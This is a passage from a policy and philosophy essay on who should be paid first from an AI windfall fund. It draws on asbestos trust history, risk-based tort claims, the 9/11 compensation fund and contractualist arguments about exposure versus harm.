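Adar and Perry would go much further than the institute. They would drop the harm requirement and let people sue over any foreseeable and unreasonable risk, rather than argue, as Finkelstein does, that risk is a kind of harm.

They argue that the present law is incoherent. Under it, a motorist owes pedestrians a duty to drive carefully and breaches that duty by driving carelessly, but the pedestrian he endangers has no claim unless he hits her. They also think this is unfair to her, because he has wronged her whether or not he hits her. Their economic argument is that courts could prevent accidents more directly by acting early against dangerous conduct than by waiting for someone to get hurt and hoping the damages deter others. They point out that Buckley couldn't even have used negligence law to get a court order stopping the exposure while it was happening.

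Their proposed remedies include court orders, punitive damages, damages based on the size of the risk, and payment of the defendant's profit from taking the risk. For example, if Buckley's employer had saved $200,000 by not buying protective equipment, a court could make it hand over that money. This remedy would suit the driver, whose complaint is partly that AI companies profit from endangering him. But he would still have to show that the risk was unreasonable.

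Schwartz and Appel criticize the institute's narrower rule, but their objections apply even more strongly to a general right to sue over risk. They quote the Illinois Supreme Court, which kept the injury requirement in 2020 because it gives judges and juries a workable test, keeps minor claims out of court and limits unpredictable liability. These are good reasons not to award cash to everyone a company has endangered, but weaker reasons to refuse a court order to stop the danger. One claimant can obtain an order that protects everybody without giving away money that injured people need.

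### Scars without symptoms

British lawmakers have disagreed about pleural plaques, a condition on the border between risk and injury. Plaques are small scars that asbestos causes on the lining of the lungs. They almost never produce symptoms and do not turn into cancer, but they show that a person has breathed asbestos, which may later cause a fatal disease. For about twenty years, English judges awarded modest damages to people who had them.

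The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ended these awards in 2007. The claimants argued that their scars, risk of disease and anxiety together amounted to damage, even if none of them did separately. The judges rejected this argument because none of the three was damage in itself, and combining them did not change that.

The Scottish Parliament disagreed, and in 2009 it passed an act that made pleural plaques an injury for which people could claim damages. Insurers failed to overturn it in the UK Supreme Court two years later. A shipyard worker with plaques can therefore sue in Glasgow but not in Newcastle. In England and Wales, the government left the earlier ruling in place but offered £5,000 to people who had started a claim before it.

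### What this means for a windfall fund

Courts are more willing to compensate people for the costs that exposure creates than for the exposure itself. This does little for the driver, even in West Virginia. Claimants there must show that they were significantly exposed compared with the general population, but the driver faces the same AI risk as everyone else. They must also need medical tests that can detect a disease early, and no medical test can detect an AI catastrophe. His neighbour has a cost to claim, the $3,000 she spent on therapy for panic attacks about AI, but many courts would treat her case as a claim for fear.

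Independent testing of AI systems for dangerous abilities may be the nearest equivalent to medical monitoring. A fund that followed the courts' example might pay for such testing before it paid anyone for being at risk.

But a windfall fund doesn't have to follow the courts. A court needs a strong reason to force one person to pay another, whereas a company that pledges part of its profits has agreed to pay. A government can decline to pay people who would win in court, and it can spend tax money on people who would lose, as the British government did with its £5,000 payments.

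The judges' worry about unlimited liability also matters less here, because a fund can pay out only what it has, even if eight billion people claim. But a fixed budget makes their worry about taking money from the injured more serious. A company that loses a second lawsuit may be able to pay from next year's earnings, but once a fund has paid the driver, it has less left for the pensioner who lost her savings to a cloned voice.

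## Who was paid first when asbestos funds ran short?

The Johns-Manville Corporation, once the leading American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 because so many people were suing it over illnesses caused by asbestos dust. The plan that rescued the company created the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, which took over its debts to those people and received most of its shares and its insurance money. Anyone with a claim then had to bring it to the trust.

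The trust is the closest real case to a windfall fund with too little money. Some claimants were dying of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes and that usually kills quickly. Others had asbestosis, which ranges from mild to fatal. Many had only pleural plaques, harmless scars that English and Scottish law treat differently. An unknown number of other people had breathed asbestos dust but would not fall ill for decades.

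### Insolvent in its second year

Judges Weinstein and Lifland (2002) describe the trust's history in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*, their opinion approving new payment rules. The trust began paying claims in 1989, about seven years after the bankruptcy stopped payments. It paid early claimants in full, and by the spring of 1990 it could not meet its obligations. The courts halted all payments, and an investigator they appointed found the trust "deeply insolvent".

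The planners had expected between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the trust's lifetime. By the end of 1992, the trust had settled about 29,000 claims and almost 172,000 were waiting. The same two judges approved a rescue plan in *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995) to give everyone still unpaid a pro rata payment. The trust compared this plan with making no change, using projections up to 2049.

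| | Pro rata payment | Payment in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | 503,921 | 71,641 |
| Claims never paid | 0 | 432,280 |
| Total paid to claimants | $4.99 billion | $2.62 billion |
| Year the money runs out | 2049 | 2000 |

The total is larger with pro rata payment partly because the trust would stop fighting claims one by one in court. It adopted a schedule of standard values for each disease, so most people only had to prove which disease they had. The trust expected running costs to be $164 per claim, compared with $2,321 under the old system. It also expected much lower legal bills.

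The percentage started at 10 and was supposed to rise to 13.6. But the 1995 plan assumed about 504,000 claims by 2049, and the trust had received 580,414 by September 2002. In 2000 and 2001 alone it received about 150,000, more than the original planners had expected in total. In June 2001 the trustees cut the percentage to 5. A lawyer for the claimants told the judges that every forecast had been too low.

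The forecasters struggled mainly to predict who would claim. They could estimate cancer cases fairly well from past exposure. But the number of claims from people with mild conditions depended on how easily lawyers could find them and file for them, and lawyers had become very good at both.

### Claimants who felt well

Weinstein and Lifland cite an estimate that two-thirds to 90 percent of the people then making asbestos claims, against any company, had no functional impairment, meaning that asbestos had not affected their ability to carry on their daily lives. Many would not have known about their condition without an X-ray. The trust could not count how many of its own claimants were unimpaired because it did not collect this information on its claim forms. In 2001, 94 percent of its claims were for conditions other than cancer, though these included disabling asbestosis. Cancer patients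 had received about 44 percent of its payments before 2000, but only 24 percent from then on.

Paying everybody the same percentage did nothing to prevent this. Under the 1995 rules, a mesothelioma claim had a standard value of $200,000, while pleural claims averaged about $12,400. About sixteen pleural claims therefore cost as much as one mesothelioma claim, and lawyers could find that many people with plaques in one morning of X-rays outside a factory.

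Some of these people may not have had plaques. When researchers re-examined 439 tyre workers who had sued after a mass screening, they found signs consistent with asbestos exposure in only 16. The trust's auditors found no disease, or a milder one than claimed, in about 41 percent of the cases they checked. Weinstein and Lifland add that the sceptical doctors sometimes disagreed among themselves, because reading a faint shadow on an X-ray is partly a matter of opinion.

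Healthy people also had good reason to file early, because in some states the time limit for suing might expire before they became seriously ill, and because they could see that the money was running out.

### The 2002 rules

In 2002, the trust negotiated a new schedule with lawyers for current claimants and a representative of future claimants. The schedule raised the value of the worst diseases, required better evidence for most categories and kept the percentage at 5 for the time being. In the table, the old values are averages for claims up to November 2002. The old and new categories do not match exactly because the new rules set stricter medical tests.

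| Condition | Old average value | New standard value | Payment at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos disease with minimal proof of exposure | No such category | $600, paid in full | $600 |
| Plaques or mild scarring | $12,426 | $12,000 | $600 |
| Milder asbestosis or pleural disease with reduced lung function | $25,104 | $25,000 | $1,250 |
| Severe asbestosis | $48,878 | $95,000 | $4,750 |
| Other cancers | $46,369 | $45,000 | $2,250 |
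| Lung cancer, weaker link to asbestos | $78,601 | About $40,000, judged case by case | About $2,000 |
| Lung cancer, stronger link to asbestos | $89,472 | $95,000 | $4,750 |
| Mesothelioma | $207,005 | $350,000 | $17,500 |

Someone with mesothelioma now received about 30 times as much as someone with plaques. But the mesothelioma payment of $17,500 was still less than the $20,000 that claimants had received when the trust paid 10 percent of the old standard value. The trustees expected cancer patients to receive between 55 and 60 percent of the money under the new rules.

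Steven Kazan, a lawyer who mainly represented seriously ill people, thought the change was too small. Another company's settlement programme paid mesothelioma victims more than 80 times as much as people with the mildest conditions. He also noticed a flaw in the flat $600 payment, which would stay the same if the percentage fell. At 4 percent, a $12,000 claim would pay only $480, so people with plaques would take the $600 and lose nothing, while everyone sicker would be paid less. Kazan and a group of law firms with similar clients wanted a separate pool of money for cancer and serious asbestosis that could not be used to pay mild claims.

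Other companies facing asbestos lawsuits wanted the trust to pay people without cancer only if they could prove impairment. The companies argued that even small payments gave lawyers a reason to run more screenings.

Weinstein and Lifland accepted that some of these proposals had merit, but they let the deal stand. The trust was meant to treat all claimants equitably, and many states recognised the claims of people with mild conditions. The judges thought it right to pay these people less, but not to exclude them almost entirely. They also doubted that they should overturn a compromise the parties had bargained hard to reach.

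That answer is reasonable for a court supervising a trust that owed money to both groups. It is less persuasive for designing a new fund, because Kazan's separate pool would have protected the sick even if the forecasts were wrong again. The judges also relied on some optimism, reporting that the trust expected to raise the percentage dramatically around June 2003. More than two years after that date, Lederer (2005) testified in the Senate that it was still 5 percent and under review.

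New claims slowed. Lederer put the total, excluding withdrawn claims, at just over 690,000 in September 2005, so the trust had received roughly 110,000 in three years. The stricter evidence rules may have helped, although several states were also making it harder for unimpaired people to sue.

### Someone to speak for people who are not yet ill

Spending a trust's money quickly benefits current claimants at the expense of future ones, who often don't yet know they will be ill. For asbestos trusts, a court therefore appoints a *legal representative for future claimants*, usually a lawyer, who argues for holding money back. McGovern (2006), who had served as a trustee, explains in *The Evolution of Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans* how American bankruptcy law came to require this representative. A court can't approve a new trust's plan without both the representative's involvement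 and the votes of 75 percent of current claimants.

The representative's powers vary. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust took over the debts of Celotex, another asbestos company. Its *Fifth Amended and Restated* (2021) procedures require the trustees to consult the representative on some matters and get the representative's consent on others. Having a representative doesn't guarantee caution, though. When the Manville trustees cut the percentage to 5 percent in 2001, both the representative of future claimants and the lawyers for current claimants contested the decision.

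McGovern found that later trusts gave much higher priority to the sickest people. Babcock & Wilcox's plan valued a mesothelioma claim at 360 times the lowest claim, compared with about 17 times under Manville's original plan. Some plans also limited the share of each year's money that could go to people without cancer to between 15 and 45 percent. These limits have much the same effect as Kazan's separate pool.

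The lawyers who negotiated these plans represented asbestos victims, and McGovern treats their choices as evidence of how the victims' side divides money when there isn't enough. The choices are useful evidence, but they reflect the lawyers' bargaining power as well as their sense of fairness. Some firms represented only cancer patients, while others had thousands of clients with mild conditions.

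### Keeping a place in the queue

Under a *deferral registry*, healthy claimants wait but keep their claims. The legal scholar Peter Schuck made the case for registries in *The Worst Should Go First* in 1992, when about a dozen federal court districts already had them. The court uses medical evidence to decide which claimants are impaired, and their cases go forward to trial. The other claimants go on a list, and the time limit for suing is paused. If someone on the list later develops asbestosis that affects their breathing, they send in the test results and their case becomes active. If they never fall ill, nobody spends money on a trial. When a court in Cook County, Illinois, set up a registry, almost half of its 1,000 pending cases went on the list.

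Schuck mainly criticised the usual rule of first come, first served. He argued that in asbestos cases it systematically favoured the wrong people. Plaques tend to appear sooner than mesothelioma, which can take 15 to 60 years, so people with harmless scars often sued before people with fatal tumours. Trials were also extremely expensive. One estimate at the time was that only about 30 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation reached the victims.

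Schuck also borrowed a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Schuck thought that people who had breathed asbestos, but didn't know whether it would make them ill, would want the sickest to go first, since they might be among them. An informal survey by a victims' group supported him. Even members without impairment said they would rather wait and claim if they became ill.

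An organisation that handled claims for twenty asbestos defendants requested and funded Schuck's article. Those companies stood to save money if healthy people waited, but some defendants' lawyers opposed registries. They feared that hearing the worst cases first would bring the biggest verdicts at the start and push their clients into bankruptcy. They also expected more claims if reserving a place was easy.

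Claimants' lawyers had a more serious worry, that the defendants might run out of money before the people on the list fell ill. Schuck replied that somebody has to bear this risk and that it should be the people who are healthy now. He considered making companies post a bond to cover later claims but thought it impractical.

His reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because some of those healthy people will become just as sick as the people paid before them. Suppose a fund has $1 million. Ten people are ill now, with claims of $100,000 each, and ten of the 90 healthy people on the list will fall ill later. If the fund pays the first ten in full, the next ten get nothing. Someone who didn't know which group she would be in would prefer the fund to pay all 20 people $50,000 each. A registry therefore needs pro rata payment as well, and that depends on a good forecast. If 20 of the healthy people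 fall ill instead of ten, and the first ten claimants have already received $50,000 each, the later claimants get only $25,000 each.

Claims for fear of cancer were another difficulty. Almost all exposed workers could make one, and many courts at the time would hear it. If fear had been enough to avoid the waiting list, almost no one would have been on it. Schuck would have made these claimants wait too, even if their fear was real, because people who were already ill needed the money more urgently.

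A registry can also push claims elsewhere. Judges Weinstein and Lifland report that the judge in charge of federal asbestos cases put claims by unimpaired people on hold. Lawyers responded by taking most of those claims to state courts and to trusts such as Manville. Weinstein and Lifland also warned that postponing a valid claim indefinitely could amount to denying it.

### The bills that failed

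Congress considered doing the same thing for the whole country. A House bill in 1999 would have made people show impairment before they could recover damages, but it never became law. In 2003 the Senate began work on a national trust fund to replace the lawsuits. By 2005 the plan was for companies and their insurers to pay in $140 billion. Mesothelioma victims would have received $1.1 million each, while people with signs of asbestos disease but no impairment would have received only the cost of medical check-ups. Critics warned that the fund would run out of money. In February 2006 the bill got 58 of the 60 votes it needed to overcome a budget objection, and it went no further.

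Biggs (2003), an actuary, told the Senate that her firm was raising its forecast of mesothelioma claims to about 41,000. She expected more of the people with the disease to claim, not more people to get it, partly because applying to a trust with free legal help is easier than going to court. An AI windfall fund that was easy to use would also draw more claims, so its planners could not estimate future claims just by counting past lawsuits.

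Without a national fund, the separate trusts kept paying claims. In recent years the Manville trust has paid 5.1 percent of each claim's value, which gives a mesothelioma victim with a standard claim $17,850. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust raised its percentage from 6.5 to 7.7 in October 2015 (*Payment Percentage Adjustment*, 2015). It has also offered fixed sums to people who want a quicker, simpler process, which it lists as $8,880 for mesothelioma and $905 for asbestosis. Most victims worked with several companies' products, so they can collect from more than one trust.

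### Check-ups now and money later

The United States takes a different approach to people exposed to dust from the World Trade Center. Since 2011 the World Trade Center Health Program has given rescue and clean-up workers annual medical examinations even if they feel well, and it treats those who develop a related illness. People who lived or worked nearby generally need symptoms to get their first examination. The separate September 11th Victim Compensation Fund pays cash, but only to people with a physical illness or injury linked to the attacks and to the families of those who died.

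This arrangement helps exposed people without taking money from sick ones, because check-ups and compensation have separate budgets. It also spares healthy people from suing for monitoring, as Lee Ann Sommerville did in West Virginia.

In February 2019, the administrator of the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund announced that its $7.4 billion would not be enough, and cut awards by half for claims already filed and by 70 percent for later ones. If two people had the same cancer and a $200,000 loss, the earlier applicant would have received $100,000 and the later one $60,000. That July, Congress promised as much money as the fund would need for decades, and the fund paid claimants the amounts it had cut. Manville's claimants had no such government guarantee, and a windfall fund's claimants might not either, unless the law creating the fund provided one.

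### Where the comparison with AI fails

The bus driver would have received nothing from the Manville trust, because even the flat $600 payment required a diagnosis. The people the judges called unimpaired still had something visible on an X-ray.

The asbestos rules fit job losses better. Workers lose their jobs to AI one at a time while others stay employed, so a fund could run a registry for workers in threatened occupations. A bookkeeper could register in 2030, keep working, and claim if her employer replaced her with AI in 2036. A representative could argue for reserving some money for her. The fund would find her claim harder to check than Manville found mesothelioma claims, because bookkeepers lose their jobs for many reasons, while mesothelioma is almost always caused by asbestos.

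A registry would do nothing for the driver if the catastrophe he fears is extinction because, as with a guarantee against it, nobody would be left to pay or collect. Asbestos disease leaves other people alive to run the trust, and a sick man can collect money or leave a claim to his family. If a worker with plaques has a 5 percent chance of developing mesothelioma, and the trust would then pay $17,500, his place on the registry is worth about $875. A fund that refuses to pay the driver now therefore needs a different reason from Schuck's, such as the greater needs of people who have already lost something.

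Even if a catastrophe left survivors, a registry might not help them much. If AI killed one person in ten, the fund could not cover the claims, and any AI shares it held might be worthless. After a permanent loss of human control, the fund might still have money, but any survivors might not be able to spend it.

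## Do people already harmed have the stronger claim?

If a fund could pay only the translator or the bus driver, most people would probably choose the translator, because she has lost her salary and he has lost nothing. Philosophers have justified that choice in several ways, some of which are more convincing for plane debris and mining accidents than for AI.

### Fifty cents for an arm

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) develops an example from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Debris from a plane hits him, and he loses his left arm. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be hit.

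Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The fund could pay that sum to each injured person, or it could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents and nothing more. Either way, it would expect to spend $5 million, and each person's expected payment before any accident would be 50 cents. But if everyone gets 50 cents, Jeb loses his arm and gets almost nothing. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell him that the 50 cents had settled the matter.

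He directs this charge at some followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose theory is called contractualism. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone can reasonably reject a rule, contractualists compare the burden it puts on her with the burden each other person would bear under a different rule. They don't add up different people's burdens, so they would not let anyone kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

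*Ex ante contractualists* compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. At that point Jeb faces only a one in a million chance of injury, which is a smaller burden than giving up flying, so he can't reasonably reject air travel. *Ex post contractualists* consider the burden on whoever is eventually hurt. Someone will almost certainly lose an arm, which is worse than giving up flying, so ex post contractualists would forbid air travel unless the injured receive enough compensation.

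Ex ante contractualists can't explain what is wrong with giving Jeb 50 cents instead of promising him $500,000 if he is hit, because the two are worth the same to him before the accident. A payment of $1 would be worth more to him, on average, than the promise.

The 50 cents would look less callous if Jeb could have bought insurance with it. A policy that paid $500,000 on a one-in-a-million chance would cost 50 cents if the insurer added nothing for costs and profit. Real insurers charge more, and many people would spend the money on something else. The translator would probably struggle to find any policy against losing her job to AI.

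### Could the exposed be paid first without abandoning Jeb?

Jeb's neighbours might say that people should help him whether or not he has a right to compensation, since anyone who finds him bleeding in his field has to get him to a hospital. Endörfer answers that if the duty to help ends at the hospital, Jeb still has no replacement for his lost earnings and no good artificial arm, although other people could easily pay for both. If the duty extends to help worth $500,000, then ex post contractualists can allow air travel too. That would remove the main reason for preferring ex ante contractualism, which is that ex post contractualists seem to forbid too many ordinary activities.

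This is a serious problem for ex ante contractualists, but a windfall fund doesn't have to decide between the theories. If people have a generous duty to help Jeb, the fund should pay him whichever theory is right.

Yunmeng Cai gives another reason to pay the injured in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022). Cai's principle, as Endörfer reports it, is that anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee its victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable degree. Such a guarantee would make everyone at risk less afraid. Endörfer supports a principle of this kind but doubts that fear can justify it. People live with one-in-a-million risks all the time without much fear, and a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for any fear they do feel.

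Many people also dislike large losses enough to pay extra to avoid them, which is why they buy insurance. Jeb might turn down $1 now if it meant getting nothing for his arm. Endörfer replies that some larger sum, say $10,000, would change Jeb's mind. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while paying the injured would cost about $5 million. But he argues that since contractualists don't add together different people's burdens, the extra cost is no objection if so many people share it that nobody pays much.

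That reply fails for a fund with a fixed budget. Suppose everyone under the flight paths would accept $2. The payments would cost $20 million, $15 million more than paying the injured, and the fund would have to take the difference from other claimants. That $15 million could have paid $500,000 each to 30 people with injuries as bad as Jeb's. Each of the 30 has a strong objection of his own, even if we don't add his burden to anyone else's.

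The fund could also pay everyone 50 cents and still give Jeb his $500,000. Endörfer points out that before the accident this combination is worth $1 to each person. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer it to paying everyone $1 and giving Jeb nothing extra.

Endörfer makes a good case for paying Jeb before his neighbours, but they all faced the same danger, and the neighbours escaped harm. By the same argument, a fund should pay the translator before colleagues who might have lost their jobs to AI but didn't. The driver faces a different danger from the one that put the translator out of work, and that danger hasn't passed. If AI becomes safe by 2045 without a catastrophe, he will be more like one of Jeb's lucky neighbours, and his claim to cash will be weaker.

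### Known and unknown victims

The translator is an identifiable person with a definite loss, while nobody knows whether AI will ever hurt the driver. Johann Frick, who defended ex ante contractualism in 2015, gives an example that seems to favour people like her. A miner is trapped and will die unless the mine pays for an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent and saving two lives on average. Frick would still rescue the miner, because the miner faces certain death and each future worker stands to lose only a two-point reduction in risk.

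Rüger (2018) replies in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this gives no reason to favour victims merely because we know who they are. The trapped miner has the strongest claim because he is certain to die.

In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You have to choose whether he shoots at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes of heavy glass, which will stop the bullets but leave the people inside with minor permanent disfigurements. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist would tell you to spare her, because death is much worse than a minor disfigurement.

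Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Rüger scores death at 0, a disfigured life at 9.5 and a healthy life at 10. Each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25. An ex ante contractualist like Frick would therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why that person should die just because the glass is opaque.

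Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, builds on similar cases that Michael Otsuka discussed in 2015. In one, a government has to release something harmful over either Florida or California to stop a comet from spreading a deadly disease. In Florida, Bob Johnson would lose a leg. In California, the release would kill the one person among forty million who has a rare genetic condition, and nobody knows who that is. Otsuka would choose Florida. He would also choose it if a giant roulette wheel determined at random which Californian would die.

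Steuwer takes from Otsuka and the philosopher Norman Daniels the idea that such "statistical" victims are still actual people with claims. But he agrees with Otsuka only about the genetic condition. The person who has it is already certain to die if the government chooses California, even if nobody can name her. Before the wheel spins, no Californian faces more than a one in forty million chance of death.

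Suppose criminals will use cloned voices to steal the savings of 1,000 pensioners next year. Nobody can say which 1,000, but they will be just as poor as this year's victims. A fund shouldn't spend all its money on this year's victims merely because it knows who they are. Asbestos trusts similarly hold money back for future claimants.

Another of Steuwer's cases shows why the driver can't rely on this argument. The government could release a gas that will probably do nothing but has a one in forty million chance of killing everyone in California. On average it would kill one person, as the wheel would. But Californians will all live or all die, so no one person will be unlucky while the others escape. Human extinction is like the gas. If its probability is 1 percent, nobody has a complaint based on more than a 1 percent chance of death, whereas the translator has certainly lost her salary.

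Steuwer uses the gas case against ex post contractualists, who would like to treat it like the wheel case because the expected number of deaths is the same. To do so, they would have to add up forty million tiny complaints, which contractualists are not supposed to do.

Even so, the driver may have a stronger claim than the translator, although her loss is certain. Everyone in Frick's mine stands to lose their life, but the driver could lose much more than the translator has lost. If he faces a 10 percent chance of dying and values his life at $1 million, his expected loss is $100,000, more than three times her $30,000 salary. An ex ante contractualist might well think he has the larger complaint.

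### Can many small claims outweigh a large one?

A fund with $30 million could replace the salaries of 1,000 translators or give $1 each to 30 million exposed people. Scanlon has a well-known example against always favoring the larger group. A worker at a television station is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can save him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. It seems clear that they should, however many millions of people are watching.

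Numbers do seem to matter when the losses are closer in size. In 2014 the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed that smaller claims should count against a larger one only if you could reasonably refuse to bear the smaller loss to save a stranger from the larger one. You couldn't reasonably refuse to bear a headache to save a stranger's life, so no number of headaches outweighs a life. But you could reasonably refuse to give up both your legs, so saving enough people's legs might outweigh saving one life.

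The driver's danger passes this test. Nobody would expect him to accept a 1 percent chance of death so that a stranger could keep a $30,000 salary. A one in forty million chance is different, because he might run a similar risk by driving her a short distance to a job interview.

Steuwer thinks a risk of death can be too small to count as a serious claim, even though death itself is so serious. Suppose doctors can save only one of two dying patients, and one of them needs an ambulance, which would put someone else at a tiny risk of death. If that risk were a serious claim, the doctors would have to let the patient who needs the ambulance die. This is a good reason to ignore minute risks, but it doesn't apply to the driver. If there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, his chance of dying in it is one in 500, 80,000 times the risk in Steuwer's examples.

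But a $1 payment wouldn't make the driver any safer, so if the fund turns him down, he loses only $1, while the translator who is turned down loses $30,000. By Voorhoeve's test, he could hardly refuse to give up $1 to replace a stranger's salary, so no number of people in his position could outweigh her claim. If the fund could instead spend the $30 million on making everyone noticeably safer, his claim would be strong, because he would have much more to lose from a refusal.

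However, even a small payment may matter a lot to someone poor. A farmer who can't afford medicine might need $49 more than a software engineer who has lost her job to AI needs another week's pay. A rule that always put people already harmed first would still pay the engineer before the farmer.

Frick accepts that saving enough people can outweigh the single largest individual claim. If the mine had 1,000 future workers, making it safer would save 20 lives on average, and he would then let the trapped miner die. He justifies this by adding a concern for people's overall well-being to his contractualism. Rüger objects that adding other principles whenever the theory gives the wrong answer makes it much less useful. John's *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) examines a similar conflict in public health, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.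 John argues that ex ante contractualism handles many such cases well but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

Most people share Frick's reaction to the larger mine, and AI safety work might protect eight billion people. If that work would greatly reduce their danger, it would be hard to justify refusing to fund it because each of them has a weaker claim than one translator.

### The case for the exposed

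If AI companies owe the driver money for endangering him, as McCarthy's theory implies, he is a creditor, while the translator is usually asking for help. A man who owes his neighbour $50 shouldn't normally give it to a poorer stranger instead. This may be the driver's best argument for cash, but it depends on a debt that many philosophers and nearly all courts would deny. Even if the debt exists, it can sometimes wait while someone else's need is urgent. And if a government spent its AI tax revenue on the translator, the companies would still owe the driver his money.

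The driver could add that a fund can always pay the translator later but may not get another chance to pay him. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* makes a similar distinction between reversible risks, where compensation can correct an unfair burden, and irreversible ones, where it can't. This is a reason to pay him early if he is going to be paid at all, but it doesn't make his claim any larger. Waiting can also harm the translator in ways that a later payment won't undo, for example if she loses her home in 2030 and the cheque comes in 2035.

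People already harmed can sometimes get money elsewhere, which is a stronger argument for favoring people exposed to catastrophic risk. British banks refund many victims of fraud, the translator may have severance pay, and the Dutch government gave parents at least €30,000. If a pensioner has lost $40,000 and her bank will refund $35,000, the fund can pay her the remaining $5,000 and have $35,000 left for someone else.

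But this is a reason to deduct what each person can recover, not to give all harmed people lower priority. The graduate whom nobody hired has no employer to sue, and the pensioner in Ohio may get nothing from her bank. Even a strong lawsuit can take years and end with no payment. The driver has other remedies too, since a government could make dangerous AI development safer or stop it, which would help him much more than $49.

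He can also point to how much is at stake. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the human species, Price suggests a rough upper limit of one in ten million, about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

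A 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 200,000 times that limit, although a risk per flight is not strictly comparable with a risk over a lifetime. Price also considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a big enough disaster. He replies that the estimates for AI are very far from tiny.

His rule gives a good reason to spend heavily on preventing a catastrophe, but not to send the driver money, since that wouldn't prevent anything. The Risk Compensation Principle is a better basis for a payment, but Bostrom and colleagues ask policymakers only to consider making one.

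### When no payment would be enough

Endörfer reaches a similar conclusion about harms that nobody can compensate, such as death. If the debris killed Jeb, an ex post contractualist would forbid flights over his farm, because his death is a much greater burden than anyone else's missed holiday.

There are exceptions. Speeding ambulances sometimes kill people, but we allow them because they save more lives than they take. An AI company could make the same argument if its systems were likely to cure enough diseases. It couldn't do so merely by pointing to cheaper translations or higher profits.

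Endörfer also calls for prohibition only if it is nearly certain that someone will suffer such a harm. The flight paths meet this condition, because with ten million people each facing a one in a million risk, the chance that debris hits at least one of them is over 99.99 percent. But if AI has a 2 percent chance of causing human extinction and no chance of killing anyone otherwise, there is a 98 percent chance that it kills nobody, so by this test an ex post contractualist needn't forbid it.

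He also gives a version of the test in which a harm is foreseeable if each person's risk is roughly one divided by the number of people at risk, so that about one victim is expected. He treats the two versions as equivalent, but they give opposite answers for a catastrophe that strikes everyone at once. A 2 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Expected deaths seem the better guide here, because it would be strange if a company could escape a ban by ensuring that its product would kill either everybody or nobody.

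Endörfer doesn't think that being able to compensate people makes every risk to them acceptable. A person may not fire a revolver at strangers' legs, for example, even if he compensates anyone he hits. The driver could likewise object to AI companies buying permission to endanger him at a price they chose.

An ex post contractualist would therefore pay the translator and, if the danger is great enough, stop the companies from endangering the driver. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a synthesis that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. This could also lead to different remedies for different people.

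### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think taking the driver's danger seriously has already hurt people like the translator. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, to which Price was replying, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of using future dangers to avoid regulation. He notes that in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating a law that covered discrimination and deepfakes, some executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them observed it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a related complaint on behalf of poorer countries, that people in rich countries worry about future suffering while "remaining ignorant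 of actual suffering".

Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing, which is weak evidence of a strategy. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success increased both investment in AI and concern about catastrophe. The paper accepts that talk of catastrophe could distract people if it was very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet and played down current harms.

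Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five of these news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

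In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about threats to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing such disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after a correction for testing multiple hypotheses.

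One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the same correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people in the third experiment, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

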